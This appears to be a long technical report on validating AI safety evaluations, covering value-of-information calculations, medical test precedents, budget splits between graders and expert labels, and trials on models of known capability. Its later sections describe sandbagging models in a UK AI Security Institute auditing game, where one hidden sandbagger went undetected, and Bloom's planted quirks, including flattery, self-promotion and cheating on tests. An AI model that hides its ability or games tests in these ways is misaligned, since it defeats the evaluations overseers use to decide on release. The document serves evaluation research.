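The team could instead run the test on the new model again. The value of doing so depends on whether errors in different runs are independent for a given sensitivity.

If the two runs are independent, a dangerous model passes both 1% of the time when the sensitivity is 0.9 and 49% of the time when it is 0.3, or 25% on average. Two passes lower the risk to 6.5%, which is enough to justify release. The expected loss falls to 5.8, so the second run is worth 2.2. Two extra runs are worth 3.4, which is more than learning the sensitivity exactly, because each independent run provides new evidence about the model, while a validation study only helps the team interpret the evidence it already has.

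If the errors are fully shared, a dangerous model that passes once will pass every time. This could happen if the test's tools don't suit that model. Further passes would leave the risk at 9.5% and the expected loss at 8, so repeating the test would be worth nothing. The validation study would still be worth 2.5.

For cases in between, let r be the correlation between two runs on a model whose true status and the test's sensitivity are both fixed. Working through the same steps gives

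Value of a second run = 2.22 − 2.62r

The value reaches zero at a correlation of about 0.85. Above that, even two passes would not justify release.

Costs also matter. Suppose an extra run costs 0.5 units and the five-model study costs 1.5. If errors are independent, the run is better, with a net value of 1.7 compared with 1.0 for the study. If the correlation between errors is above about 0.3, the study is better. A team that knows neither the sensitivity nor the correlation can't tell which option is better just by counting passes, because a good test of a harmless model and a bad test of a dangerous one can both produce a long series of passes.

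A validation study and additional runs can also substitute for each other. If a model had passed three independent runs, even a sensitivity of 0.3 would leave the risk at about 9.1%, right at the threshold, so learning the sensitivity would be worth almost nothing. If the runs fully shared their errors, three passes would be no more informative than one, and the study would keep its value.

Repetition also shows why a team shouldn't value tests one at a time. The first run in this example is worth nothing by itself, but two independent runs together are worth 2.2, so a team that did a run only if that run alone could improve the decision would never start. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) calls this approach "myopic". Designers of medical expert systems adopted it because the number of possible test sequences grows exponentially with the number of tests.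 Valuing each step alone can also make validation look worthless, because a study of a test's sensitivity has no value to a team that isn't going to use the test.

A team may also be able to reuse the results of a validation study. Fenwick and colleagues multiply the value per decision by the number of decisions a study will inform, then subtract its cost. If the team faced ten such release decisions, the five-model study could be worth up to 25 in total, while an extra run would provide information about only one model. The study could be worth that much only if the error rates stay the same for all ten decisions. Fenwick and colleagues warn that results can depend heavily on how long the information is assumed to stay useful, and that published analyses often choose 10 to 20 years without a clear justification. For an AI test, that period ends when new models or new ways of running the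 test change its error rates.

### Medical precedents

Medical statisticians have adapted these methods to diagnostic tests. Chen and Willan (2014), in *Value of information methods for assessing a new diagnostic test*, ask whether there is enough evidence to make a decision about a new test and, if not, how large the next study should be. They derive the expected loss from adopting a strategy that includes the test, and the expected value of a future study, both when the prevalence of the disease is known and when it isn't. Chen (2014), in *Using Value of Information Methods to Determine Optimal Designs for Research*, covers studies meant to improve estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The best sample size maximizes the value of the information minus the cost of the study. Chen also allows sensitivity and specificity to be correlated, as they might be in an AI test if, for example,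 a strict grader produces fewer false alarms but misses more successes.

Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*, address the closest medical equivalent to validating an AI test. A hospital has a statistical model that predicts which patients are at high risk, and wants to know whether to validate it on local patients before using it. The hospital can treat nobody, treat everybody, or treat the patients whose predicted risk is above a threshold z. The paper scores the third strategy by its net benefit:

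Net benefit = prevalence × Se − (1 − prevalence) × (1 − Sp) × z/(1 − z)

The last factor determines how many false alarms cancel out one correct detection. At a threshold of 2%, it is 1/49, so 49 false alarms cancel out one detection. In the release example, the threshold is 1/11 and the factor is 1/10, which matches the ratio of the losses, 10 to 100. Treating everybody corresponds to restricting every model, and treating nobody corresponds to releasing every model.

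The fastest of the paper's three algorithms describes each uncertain rate with a beta distribution, which works like a record of past successes and failures. Each round of the simulation has four steps:

1. Draw a true prevalence, sensitivity and specificity from the current beliefs.
2. Simulate a validation study of the planned size using those true values.
3. Update the beliefs with the simulated results, and choose the strategy that now looks best.
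4. Record how well that strategy really does under the true values from step 1.

After many rounds, the average net benefit minus that of the best strategy under current beliefs is the value of the study.

The same approach can be used with a continuous range of sensitivities in the release example instead of two possible values. If every sensitivity from 0 to 1 is equally likely, learning it exactly is worth 1.4 and the five-model study is worth 1.1. Unlike a random sample of patients, which also shows how common the disease is, a set of models chosen because they are dangerous can't be used to estimate how likely the next model is to be dangerous.

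Sadatsafavi and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They fitted the model to 17,796 patients from outside the United States, then assumed that the only American evidence was a sample of 500 patients, 43 of whom had died. At a risk threshold of 2%, validating the model on another 1,000 Americans was worth 0.00101 correct detections per patient. Over the 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year, that is 806 more correct detections, or 39,500 fewer false alarms. Perfect information would be worth 1,004 more correct detections. Studies of more than 4,000 patients added little further value.

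At thresholds of 5% and 10%, using the model was clearly the best choice, so perfect information was worth nothing and no study of any size could have had value. This was true even though the researchers had the same 500 patients and similarly limited knowledge of the model's accuracy.

Aiming for a good decision can also require less data than aiming for a precise estimate. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, planned the validation of a model that predicts which hospital patients with Covid-19 will deteriorate. A conventional calculation, based on the precision of several accuracy measures, gave a sample size of 1,056 patients. Calculations based on value of information gave considerably smaller samples than those needed to estimate precisely how well predicted risks match observed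 ones. They also propose reporting a study's value as a share of the value of perfect information. By that measure, the five-model study provides 88% of the value of knowing the sensitivity exactly.

### If the beliefs and losses are guesses

The 20% chance of danger and the cost of a dangerous release are both judgements, so a reader could object that the inputs are invented. Rothery and colleagues accept that the result always depends on how the analyst describes the uncertainty. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* advises particular caution with black-box machine-learning models, because their many free parameters can make a wrong assumption damaging.

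Fenwick and colleagues point out that an analyst who omits a quantity because there is little evidence about it is treating it as known. They recommend giving it a wide probability distribution instead, based on expert judgement if necessary. A team that decides without any calculation also makes assumptions about the risks and losses, though it may never have stated them.

The usual response is to repeat the calculation with different inputs and see whether the conclusion changes. This is called sensitivity analysis, though "sensitivity" here is unrelated to a test's detection rate. In the next table, only the starting probability of danger changes.

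| Starting probability of danger | Learning the sensitivity exactly | Five known-capability models | One extra independent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 15% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A starting probability of 20% is close to the most favourable case for validation. At 10%, the team would release after a pass even if the sensitivity were 0.3, and at 50% it would restrict even if the sensitivity were 0.9. Learning the sensitivity has value only when the starting probability is between about 12% and 49%. Two people who put the starting probability at 15% and 30% could therefore agree that a cheap validation study is worthwhile, although they would disagree about the extra run.

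With the starting probability back at 20%, learning the sensitivity has value if the loss from releasing a dangerous model is between 54 and 380 units, or roughly 5 to 38 times the loss from restricting a harmless one. At 1,000 units, the release threshold would be 1%, and a pass would leave too much risk to release the model even if the test's sensitivity were 0.9. At 50 units, the team would release after any pass. This matters when a developer would bear only part of the harm its model could cause. If the full loss is 100 units but the developer would bear only 50, the five-model study is worth about 2.5 units to society and nothing to the developer.

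Real studies can depend just as much on such values. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size* considered a new trial of an alcohol intervention for people with HIV in East Africa. When the analysis valued a year of healthy life at $2,473, the best design had 200 participants and a net value of $67,000. The trial wasn't worth running at either $1,014 or $3,042. As in the release example, the information had the most value in the middle of the range.

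Allenbrand, of the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics, suggests reporting the range of losses over which a testing strategy remains the best choice. People who disagree about the exact figures can then check whether their disagreement affects the decision. *Decision curve analysis* describes the simpler alternative of reporting the probability that a strategy is the best one available. In the release example, following the test has a 50% probability of being better than always restricting. That figure shows that the choice is in doubt, but it still depends on the same guesses and doesn't show how much a study is worth.

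Some teams may prefer to give a range for the sensitivity without assigning probabilities within it. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (Obradović and Ziegler, 2026) shows that a test can then increase uncertainty whatever its result. Suppose the sensitivity in the release example could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.9. At 0.05, the test would flag dangerous and harmless models equally often, so it would carry no information. The risk would be 20% before the test, somewhere from 3% to 20% after a pass, and somewhere from 20% to 82% after a flag. A doctor who judges each option by its worst case would not pay for such a test.

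That rule can't give validation a positive value in the release example either. In the worst case, the study shows a sensitivity of 0.3, the team restricts the model as it would have anyway, and the loss is still 8. To value a study that might have a better result, the team has to estimate how likely that result is.

Validation doesn't always narrow the range enough. Obradović and Ziegler reexamined an influential study of chest scans for Covid-19, which reported a sensitivity of 96.5% compared with a laboratory test. Because the laboratory test was imperfect, the data couldn't rule out that a scan would increase uncertainty, whatever its result.

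The most serious errors may come from possibilities the calculation leaves out. The value of 2.5 for the five-model study depends on the test working as well on the new model as on models like the five. If there is only a 50% chance of that, and the study's results are otherwise irrelevant to the new model, the study's value falls to 1.1. Rothery and colleagues recommend including this kind of structural uncertainty wherever possible, because ignoring it amounts to assuming that the model behind the calculation is perfect.

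## Dividing a budget between validation and testing

A team that validates a test must divide its budget between validating the test and running it. If the team wants to estimate a rate, such as how often a model complies with dangerous requests, it can calculate the best split from the variance formula for a corrected score. The split depends on how much uncertainty each kind of observation contributes and how much each one costs.

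### The square-root rule

In the precision-floor example, the true compliance rate is 10%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The team can buy automated test runs, expert labels on harmless responses (negative cases) and expert labels on compliant responses (positive cases). Each observation of kind i costs cᵢ, and buying nᵢ of them adds aᵢ/nᵢ to the variance of the result, where aᵢ is that kind's variance coefficient. The team wants to minimize the total variance within its budget.

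One more dollar buys 1/cᵢ observations of kind i, and each extra observation lowers the variance by about aᵢ/nᵢ². The dollar therefore lowers the variance by

aᵢ / (cᵢnᵢ²)

If this were higher for labels than for runs, the team could reduce the variance by moving a dollar from runs to labels. In the best plan it is the same for every kind, which happens when

nᵢ is proportional to √(aᵢ / cᵢ)

Under this square-root rule, the spending on each kind of observation (its number times its price) is proportional to √(aᵢcᵢ). A higher price therefore means fewer observations but a larger share of the spending. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for dividing money between an AI grader and the human labels that calibrate it. The rule extends a 1934 result by the statistician Jerzy Neyman on how to divide a survey sample among groups.

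Suppose a run costs $1, an expert label costs $50, and the team has $10,000.

| | Variance coefficient | Number to buy | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated runs | 0.288 | 1,460 | 15% |
| Negative cases | 0.149 | 149 | 74% |
| Positive cases | 0.003 | 22 | 11% |

This plan gives a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If labels cost $200 each, the team should buy 46 instead of 171, but spend 92% of the budget on them instead of 85%.

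A team that treated validation as a formality might spend 95% of its budget on runs, leaving enough for 9,500 runs and ten labels. If it labeled five positive and five negative cases, the standard error would be about 17 points, larger than the rate the team is trying to measure. The best split of the ten labels would only reduce the error to 14 points. Every row of the next table uses the best split.

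| Share spent on labels | Runs | Labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,500 | 10 | 14 points |
| 25% | 7,500 | 50 | 6.3 points |
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 4.5 points |
| 70% | 3,000 | 140 | 3.9 points |
| 85% | 1,500 | 170 | 3.7 points |
| 95% | 500 | 190 | 4.0 points |

Any share from 70% to 95% comes within 0.4 points of the best result, so the team needs only a rough idea of the coefficients. It can also check a plan without recalculating it. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that in the best plan, each kind of observation accounts for the same share of the variance as of the spending. A plan with 9,500 runs and ten labels fails this check, because the labels receive 5% of the money but cause more than 99% of the variance.

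The rule also gives the smallest budget that can reach a target:

Minimum budget = (sum of √(aᵢcᵢ))² / target variance

For a standard error of 2 points, this plan would need about $33,600.

If runs are correlated, the team should increase the coefficient for runs. With prompts in families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, as in Kaur's example, the coefficient is 3.4 times as large and the best plan has about 2,400 runs instead of 1,460. It would be better to use those runs on new families than on more prompts in existing ones. The rule doesn't cover errors that affect every run equally.

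### Dividing a fixed supply of antibody tests

Epidemiologists face the same choice when a new disease appears and test kits are scarce. They can use a kit on a member of the public or on a laboratory sample whose status they already know. *Optimizing prevalence estimates for a novel pathogen* (Larremore, Fosdick and colleagues, 2022) compares the two uses with a Bayesian model that analyses survey and validation results together.

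In their first example, a survey of 500 people finds 75 positives. The laboratory has validated the test on 50 infected and 50 uninfected samples, and the 95% interval for the share of people infected runs from 5.4% to 18.2%. Doubling the validation samples to 200, with the same proportions of correct results and the same survey size, narrows the interval by 24%, to between 8.4% and 18.0%. Knowing the error rates perfectly would narrow it by a further 30%, so each additional validation sample helps less than the one before.

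Larremore and colleagues then looked for the best way to divide 1,000 tests between the survey and validation, assuming that 15% of people were infected and that the test had a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.98. They found that about a third of the tests should go to validation, with at least twice as many uninfected samples as infected ones. The square-root rule gives nearly the same answer when every test costs the same: about 700 survey tests, 230 uninfected samples and 70 infected ones. Their analysis did not include costs. If a validation sample cost 50 times as much as a survey test, the square-root rule would put 75% of the money into validation.

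Survey results can also improve the estimate of the test's accuracy. In another example, the test gives the right result for 95 of 100 uninfected samples, which suggests a specificity of about 0.95. A survey of 1,000 people then finds only ten positives, although a test with that specificity would produce about 50 false positives even if nobody were infected. So few positives are plausible only if the specificity is higher than the laboratory estimate. The joint analysis raises the average estimate of specificity from 0.941 to 0.961.

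AI evaluators can use the same reasoning. If a grader flags compliant responses more often than harmless ones, its false-alarm rate can't exceed its overall flag rate. A grader that flags 2% of 5,000 responses must therefore have a specificity of about 98% or higher, and the team can use fewer negative cases in validation. At the 17% flag rate in the example above, specificity could be as low as 83%, so the runs put only a loose limit on the false-alarm rate.

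All of this depends on the validation samples resembling the people in the survey. Early Covid-19 studies took their infected samples only from people with symptoms and confirmed infections, so the samples did not represent the antibody responses of people without symptoms. An AI team has the same problem if its positive cases are all blatant compliance but the model under test complies more subtly.

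### Splitting the labels after a pilot

The square-root rule needs the error rates that the validation study is supposed to measure. Lee and colleagues deal with this by starting with a small pilot:

1. Label ten positive and ten negative cases, and record how many the grader gets right.
2. Add one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary error to each group, then estimate the sensitivity and specificity.
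3. Divide the estimated false-alarm rate by the estimated miss rate to get the error ratio, κ.
4. If m is the total number of labels and Q is the grader's flag rate, set the number of positive cases to m / [1 + (1/Q − 1)√κ]. The rest are negative cases, with at least ten of each kind.

Suppose the pilot grader is right on eight of ten positive cases and nine of ten negative ones. The adjusted estimates are 0.75 and 0.83, so κ is 0.67. With 171 labels and a flag rate of 17%, the formula assigns 34 labels to positive cases and 137 to negative ones. The ideal split was 22 and 149, but using the formula's split instead adds less than 0.1 points to the standard error. In simulations with 200 labels, Lee and colleagues got shorter intervals from this method than from an equal split.

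The formula uses the raw flag rate, although the ideal split depends on the true rate. Using the raw rate makes the formula less exact but more stable. With the adjusted pilot estimates above, the corrected rate would be 0.6%, although the true rate is 10%. A team that put 0.6% into the formula would add almost no positive cases beyond the pilot.

The imaginary answers in step 2 are also needed because a grader with a specificity of 0.9 has a 35% chance of getting all ten negative cases right. If that happens, its specificity would look perfect without the imaginary answers, and the square-root rule would recommend no further negative cases, which are the ones the team most needs. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) describes this failure in experiments that compare two treatments. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that using a small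 pilot to divide a sample can give less precise results than an equal split, particularly if the two groups are about equally variable.

Here the pilot barely affects the split. If the team ignored it and made 17% of its labels positive to match the flag rate, the standard error would still be 3.7 points. An equal split would raise it to 4.4. The main reason to favour negative cases is the low rate of compliance, and the runs already show that it is probably low. The pilot is more useful for checking whether the grader is good enough to use.

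Finding positive cases can be expensive. If one response in ten is compliant, experts would have to label about 220 random responses to find 22, at a cost of $11,000. Labeling only the responses the grader flagged would be cheaper, but the grader would then appear to catch every positive case, because the sample would exclude any it missed. A random sample of 171 responses avoids this problem. It would contain about 17 positive cases, and the standard error would still be 3.7 points.

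### When experts should label the test responses themselves

Expert labels can also measure the compliance rate directly, as in the precision-floor example. Spending the full $10,000 on labels for 200 random test responses would give a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 3.7 points for the best plan that uses labels only to correct the grader.

Choi and colleagues give a formula for making this comparison. They divide the number of labels needed for direct estimation by the number needed to calibrate the grader to the same precision, assuming an unlimited number of automated runs:

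Label efficiency = T(1 − T)J² / [T√(Se(1 − Se)) + (1 − T)√(Sp(1 − Sp))]²

As before, T is the true rate and J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. An efficiency below 1 means direct labelling is cheaper whatever a label costs. The efficiency in the example is 0.46, so direct labelling needs fewer than half as many labels and no automated runs.

They tested this by having eight AI models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and answerer had an efficiency above 1, and none did on a similar exam with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but its efficiency was only 0.25, so calibrating it would take four times as many labels as direct estimation. The best pairing was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, with an accuracy of 89% and an efficiency of 1.45. In the six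 pairings with an efficiency above 1, the judge saved money if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from 9 cents to $21.55 across the pairings. These figures exclude the cost of finding enough correct and incorrect answers for calibration.

Experts can improve direct labelling by dividing the responses into groups. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then used 200 labels to estimate its accuracy. The typical error was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.5 points when larger groups got proportionally more. The best possible division, which required knowing the answers in advance, reduced the error only to 2.4 points. The model's stated confidence was often wrong, but the method uses it only to sort answers into groups.

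Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, combine a cheap rater with an expensive one. The cheap rater scores every response, and the expensive rater scores a random fraction π of them. The difference between the two scores on that fraction corrects the overall average, which keeps the estimate unbiased however poor the cheap rater is. The best fraction is

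π = √[(cheap price / expensive price) × e / (V − e)]

Here e is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores, and V is the variance of the expensive rater's scores. If e is close to or above V, the cheap rater adds nothing and the expensive one should score everything.

In the example, V is 0.09. The grader disagrees with the experts on 11% of responses, so e is 0.11, and under the rule the team should use only experts. This changes if the team turns the grader's verdicts into probabilities, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do. About 47% of flagged responses are truly compliant, compared with 2% of the others. Scoring responses as 0.47 or 0.02 instead of 1 or 0 reduces e to 0.062. Under the rule, the team should then send 21% of responses to the experts, and $10,000 buys about 870 graded responses, 183 of them with an expert label. The standard error is 1.9 points, slightly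 lower than the 2.1 from experts alone.

If some responses are harder to grade, the team can send more of the harder ones to the experts. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this while estimating how often GPT-4 gave a better answer than Claude 2.1 on prompts from Chatbot Arena. Their method reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget needed when using only the expensive rater. They had learned the method's settings from comparisons between other models, and the improvements were smaller when they learned them from 200 fully labelled examples instead. Both raters in the Arena test were AI models, so the result doesn't show how much a team would save on human experts. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) presents a related method for dividing money among several AI graders when their prices are known but their variability isn't.

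### Validation that serves several models

Correcting a grader becomes more attractive when one calibration set serves several models. The team pays for the labels once, while direct labelling needs new labels for every model. A simple way to include this in the square-root rule is to divide the price of a label by the number of models it will serve:

Effective price of a label = price / K

K = models tested per year × years before the validation expires

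The next table assumes a budget of $10,000 per model, the same compliance rate for every model, and a grader with constant error rates.

| Models served (K) | Effective price per label | Labels in the shared set | Runs per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 171 | 1,460 | 3.7 points |
| 2 | $25 | 322 | 1,950 | 2.8 points |
| 4 | $12.50 | 596 | 2,550 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | $5 | 1,297 | 3,510 | 1.5 points |

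Direct labelling would give 2.1 points in every row, so the shared calibration set matches it at about four models. A team that tests eight models a year would reach that point if the calibration set stayed valid for six months. If the set stayed valid for 15 months, it would cover ten models and be clearly better than direct labelling.

Reusing a validation study across models justifies making it much larger. With ten models, the team should spend about $65,000 on labels, compared with $8,550 for one model. The ratio of labels to runs on each model also rises, but labels should fall from 85% to 65% of total spending because the team has to pay for runs on every model.

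A validation study can go out of date when models become too capable for the test, even if the grader's error rates stay the same. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that they no longer distinguished well between models. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Expert-curated benchmarks lasted longer, but keeping the test data private made no clear difference. These findings favour validating a new, expert-curated test over an old one that most current models already solve.

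The team can label some of each new model's responses to check whether the old error rates still hold. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels. With ten models, 50 labels per model would use $2,500 of each model's $10,000 and raise the standard error from 1.5 to about 1.8 points, which is still lower than with direct labelling. Using 200 labels per model would take the whole budget, and those labels would measure the rate directly anyway.

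### What runs and labels cost

The cost of a run varies widely. Im's simulated customer-service conversations cost less than 5 cents each, including grading. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 per run. A single pass through GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, can cost $2,829 with a leading model. Another project found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent set-ups on identical tasks.

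A team with expensive runs has good reason to spend a larger share of its budget on testing than one with cheap runs. If a run in the example cost $33 instead of $1, the team should divide its money about equally between runs and labels, buying roughly 150 runs and 100 labels. The standard error would rise to 6.2 points.

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities could cost millions of dollars a year, and notes that running a model with a given capability soon becomes much cheaper. If expert labels don't also become cheaper, a team that repeats an evaluation later should buy more runs but spend a larger share of its budget on labels.

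### A plan in four stages

The team can buy observations in batches and use each batch to plan the next, rather than commit its whole budget at the start. In the original example, with $10,000 and one model, the stages might go as follows.

1. Pilot. Buy 500 runs, ten positive cases and ten negative cases for $1,500. These numbers are all below what the final plan is likely to need, so none of the money is wasted. The standard error at this point is about 13 points.

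2. Re-estimate. Update the flag rate, error rates and prices, then compare the corrected grader with direct labelling and with a mixture of the two. If J is close to zero, drop the grader. If the team keeps it, perhaps because it will test more models later, it should check whether each kind of observation has the same share of the variance as of the spending. After this pilot, labels account for 96% of the variance but only 67% of the spending.

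3. Reallocate. Spend the next $4,000 on 80 labels, nearly all of them negative cases. The standard error falls to 5.0 points. Labels now account for 77% of the variance and 91% of the spending, so the next money should go to runs first. If the team spends everything, it ends with 1,450 runs and 171 labels.

4. Stop when the remaining uncertainty can't change the decision, or when the next batch would cost more than the improvement it could bring.

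Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, turn the first of these stopping conditions into a calculation. They consider a company that must assign language models to different jobs within a budget. They first find the best assignment using each model's estimated quality. Then they solve the problem again, rating that assignment as low as the evidence allows and every alternative as high as it allows. If the same assignment wins, the company can stop collecting evidence. Otherwise it should collect more only about the models and jobs where the two solutions differ.

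A release team can apply the same check to the ends of its interval. With an estimate of 10% and a standard error of 3.7 points, the 95% interval runs from 2.8% to 17.2%. A team that would restrict the model only at a rate above 20% can stop. It should decide in advance when to check, because stopping the first time the interval looks favourable makes the result seem more certain than it is.

The evidence does not always settle the question. Khosravi and Huo used clicks and likes on a video platform to measure how far a convenient score can differ from the outcome that matters. With errors of that size, their method settled only 1 of 210 test cases, and re-evaluating randomly chosen requests did not remove the errors.

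A team can use the minimum-budget formula to check for this before it spends the rest of its money. If the release threshold were 12%, the team would need a standard error of about 1 percentage point to distinguish an estimate of 10% from the threshold. That would cost about $129,000 with the corrected grader or $43,000 with direct labelling, so a team with $8,500 left after its pilot should look for a different kind of evidence.

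## Testing the test on models of known capability

A team can check whether the whole test would catch a dangerous model by running it on models whose capabilities are already known. Correcting a grader's errors doesn't show this. In the release example, testing five such models was worth about 2.5 units. The hard parts are getting suitable models and deciding how far the results apply to other models.

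### The procedure

1. Define what the test must detect. Decide how strong the capability or behaviour has to be, and which test result will count as a detection.
2. Obtain models that have the property and comparable models that lack it. Confirm both without using the test itself.
3. Hide from the evaluators which models are which, and how many there are of each.
4. Run the normal protocol, with the same tools, staff and time as in a real evaluation.
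5. Count the detections among models that have the property and the false alarms among models that lack it.
6. Report both rates, with intervals based on the number of models.

An exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute shows how much care the early steps can take. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how one team prepared five models and another tried to work out which were sandbagging, or hiding their ability during tests. A model counted as a sandbagger only if the first team could show that it was able to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task than it normally did. A harmless model had to stay within five points of the original model's score, because a larger drop might itself have been hidden ability. Without these checks, when a test found no hidden ability, nobody could have known whether the test had missed it or the model had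 none.

The evaluators didn't know which models were sandbagging or how the other team had trained them. They also couldn't compare the five models with one another, since the exercise was meant to resemble the evaluation of a single new model. A referee enforced the rules, and a trial game beforehand checked for leaks. After the answers were revealed, the researchers tried further methods, and some looked promising. They don't consider these later results strong evidence that the evaluators could have won, because anyone who knows the answers can keep adjusting a method until it produces the right ones.

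### How many models a study needs

A test with sensitivity Se will catch all of n independent dangerous models with probability Seⁿ. If the sensitivity were 90%, the test would catch all 29 of 29 models less than 5% of the time, so catching all 29 supports a sensitivity above 90% with 95% confidence. The table gives the number of models needed for three target sensitivities. The lowest target is the sensitivity at which a pass began to justify release in the earlier example.

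| Sensitivity to support | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

The same numbers apply to specificity, with harmless models in place of dangerous ones and false alarms in place of misses.

Small studies leave wide intervals. If a test detects nine of ten models, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from roughly 55% to 99.7%. A good test can also fail a strict target by chance. A test with a true sensitivity of 95% would detect all 29 of 29 models only 23% of the time, so a team that needs to show 90% sensitivity should plan for more than 29 models and decide in advance how many misses to allow.

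Extra transcripts can't make up for a shortage of models. Running a test 50 times on one altered model gives a good estimate of how often that model shows its trait. But if the test's scenarios never trigger the trait, it will be absent from all 50 transcripts for the same reason. For predicting whether the test will work on the next model, those 50 transcripts count as one observation. This is the problem of correlated test runs discussed earlier, with the correlation close to 1.

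### Where the models come from

The easiest way to make a model of known capability is to give an ordinary model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that tells it to show a trait. The team knows which trait it asked for but still has to check that the model followed the instruction. A prompt can't add a skill the model lacks, so this approach suits tests of behaviour better than tests of capability.

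Prompted traits may also be unusually easy to notice. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, that should appear only in a relevant context. Models that learned a quirk through training showed it in an average of 0.14% of responses to unrelated questions, while prompted models showed it in up to 12.5%.

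Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, puts the trait into the model itself. Researchers call the result a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. A model can be fine-tuned to show the trait only in narrow circumstances and without any visible instruction, which makes it a more demanding case. However, the training can also change the model in other ways. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that both showed a planted trait about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. A test that caught only the second might have been detecting this damage rather than the trait.

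Wang and colleagues recommend checking that the planted trait appears when it should and not otherwise, that the model has kept its general abilities, and that its outputs and internal activity still look natural. All 11 earlier projects they reviewed had measured the planted trait, but only four had reported a full check of general knowledge. A team that borrows altered models should also check the planted trait again. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) took models from a public collection, screened them against preset criteria for how clearly each one showed its behaviour, and tested seven.

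The most realistic test cases are unaltered models that independent evidence shows to have or lack the skill or behaviour in question. For a dangerous skill, that evidence might be a study in which novices complete more of a task with the model's help than without it, and for a behaviour, it might be other researchers' records. For example, an earlier study had found that Google's Gemma 3 expressed apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Kane and colleagues compared it with two models in which that study had not found the behaviour.

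Natural cases are scarce. Showing that a model lacks a behaviour is also harder than showing that it has one, because a search that finds no sign of the behaviour may have missed it. Known natural cases are the ones somebody has managed to find, so a test may do better on them than on traits that no search has found yet.

### Bloom and the ten quirks

Bloom is an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios for a chosen behaviour, runs them on a model and has another AI model score each conversation from 1 to 10. Its main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Nobody knows how common most behaviours are in real models, so Bloom's developers, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025), checked this rate on test cases they made themselves. They wrote ten system prompts, each of which gave Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 a different quirk, such as flattery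 or growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. For each quirk, Bloom ran 50 conversations with the prompted model and 50 with the same model without the prompt, and the researchers repeated the comparison three times. They hid the prompts from the AI models that ran and scored the conversations.

Bloom separated the altered model from the ordinary one for every quirk except self-promotion, or nine of the ten. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model did promote itself about as often as the altered one. In the version of the experiment where Bloom saw example transcripts, the rates were about 65% for the ordinary model and 57% for the altered one, according to Anthropic's chart.

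In the tenth case, the comparison model was supposed to lack the trait but had it, so the result was not a miss by Bloom. Bloom's score is nine of ten if that result counts as a miss (the interval of 55% to 99.7% above) and nine of nine if it is left out (an interval of 66% to 100%). The experiment's conversations, of which there were at least 3,000, don't narrow either interval. All ten altered models also came from two underlying models made by one company.

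Telling an altered model from its unaltered version is also easier than detecting a trait in a new model, which has no such version to compare against. A team testing a new model has to choose a cut-off for the elicitation rate. In Anthropic's chart, one altered model showed its quirk in only about 12% of conversations, while an ordinary model wrote code that cheated on its tests in about 39%. No single cut-off would have separated all the altered models from the ordinary ones, so the team would need to set one for each behaviour and then measure the false alarms.

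The check also covers only one configuration of the tool. When Gupta and colleagues used GPT-5 to conduct the conversations, the model altered to show growing enthusiasm scored only about one point higher than the baseline, compared with about six points when other models conducted them. A team that changed the model conducting the conversations without repeating the check could lose most of its ability to detect that trait.

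### Blind tests of whole audits

In the UK AI Security Institute's game, two of the five models were sandbagging and three were harmless. The evaluators had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which they could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They caught one sandbagger but also flagged all three harmless models. They concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other sandbagger.

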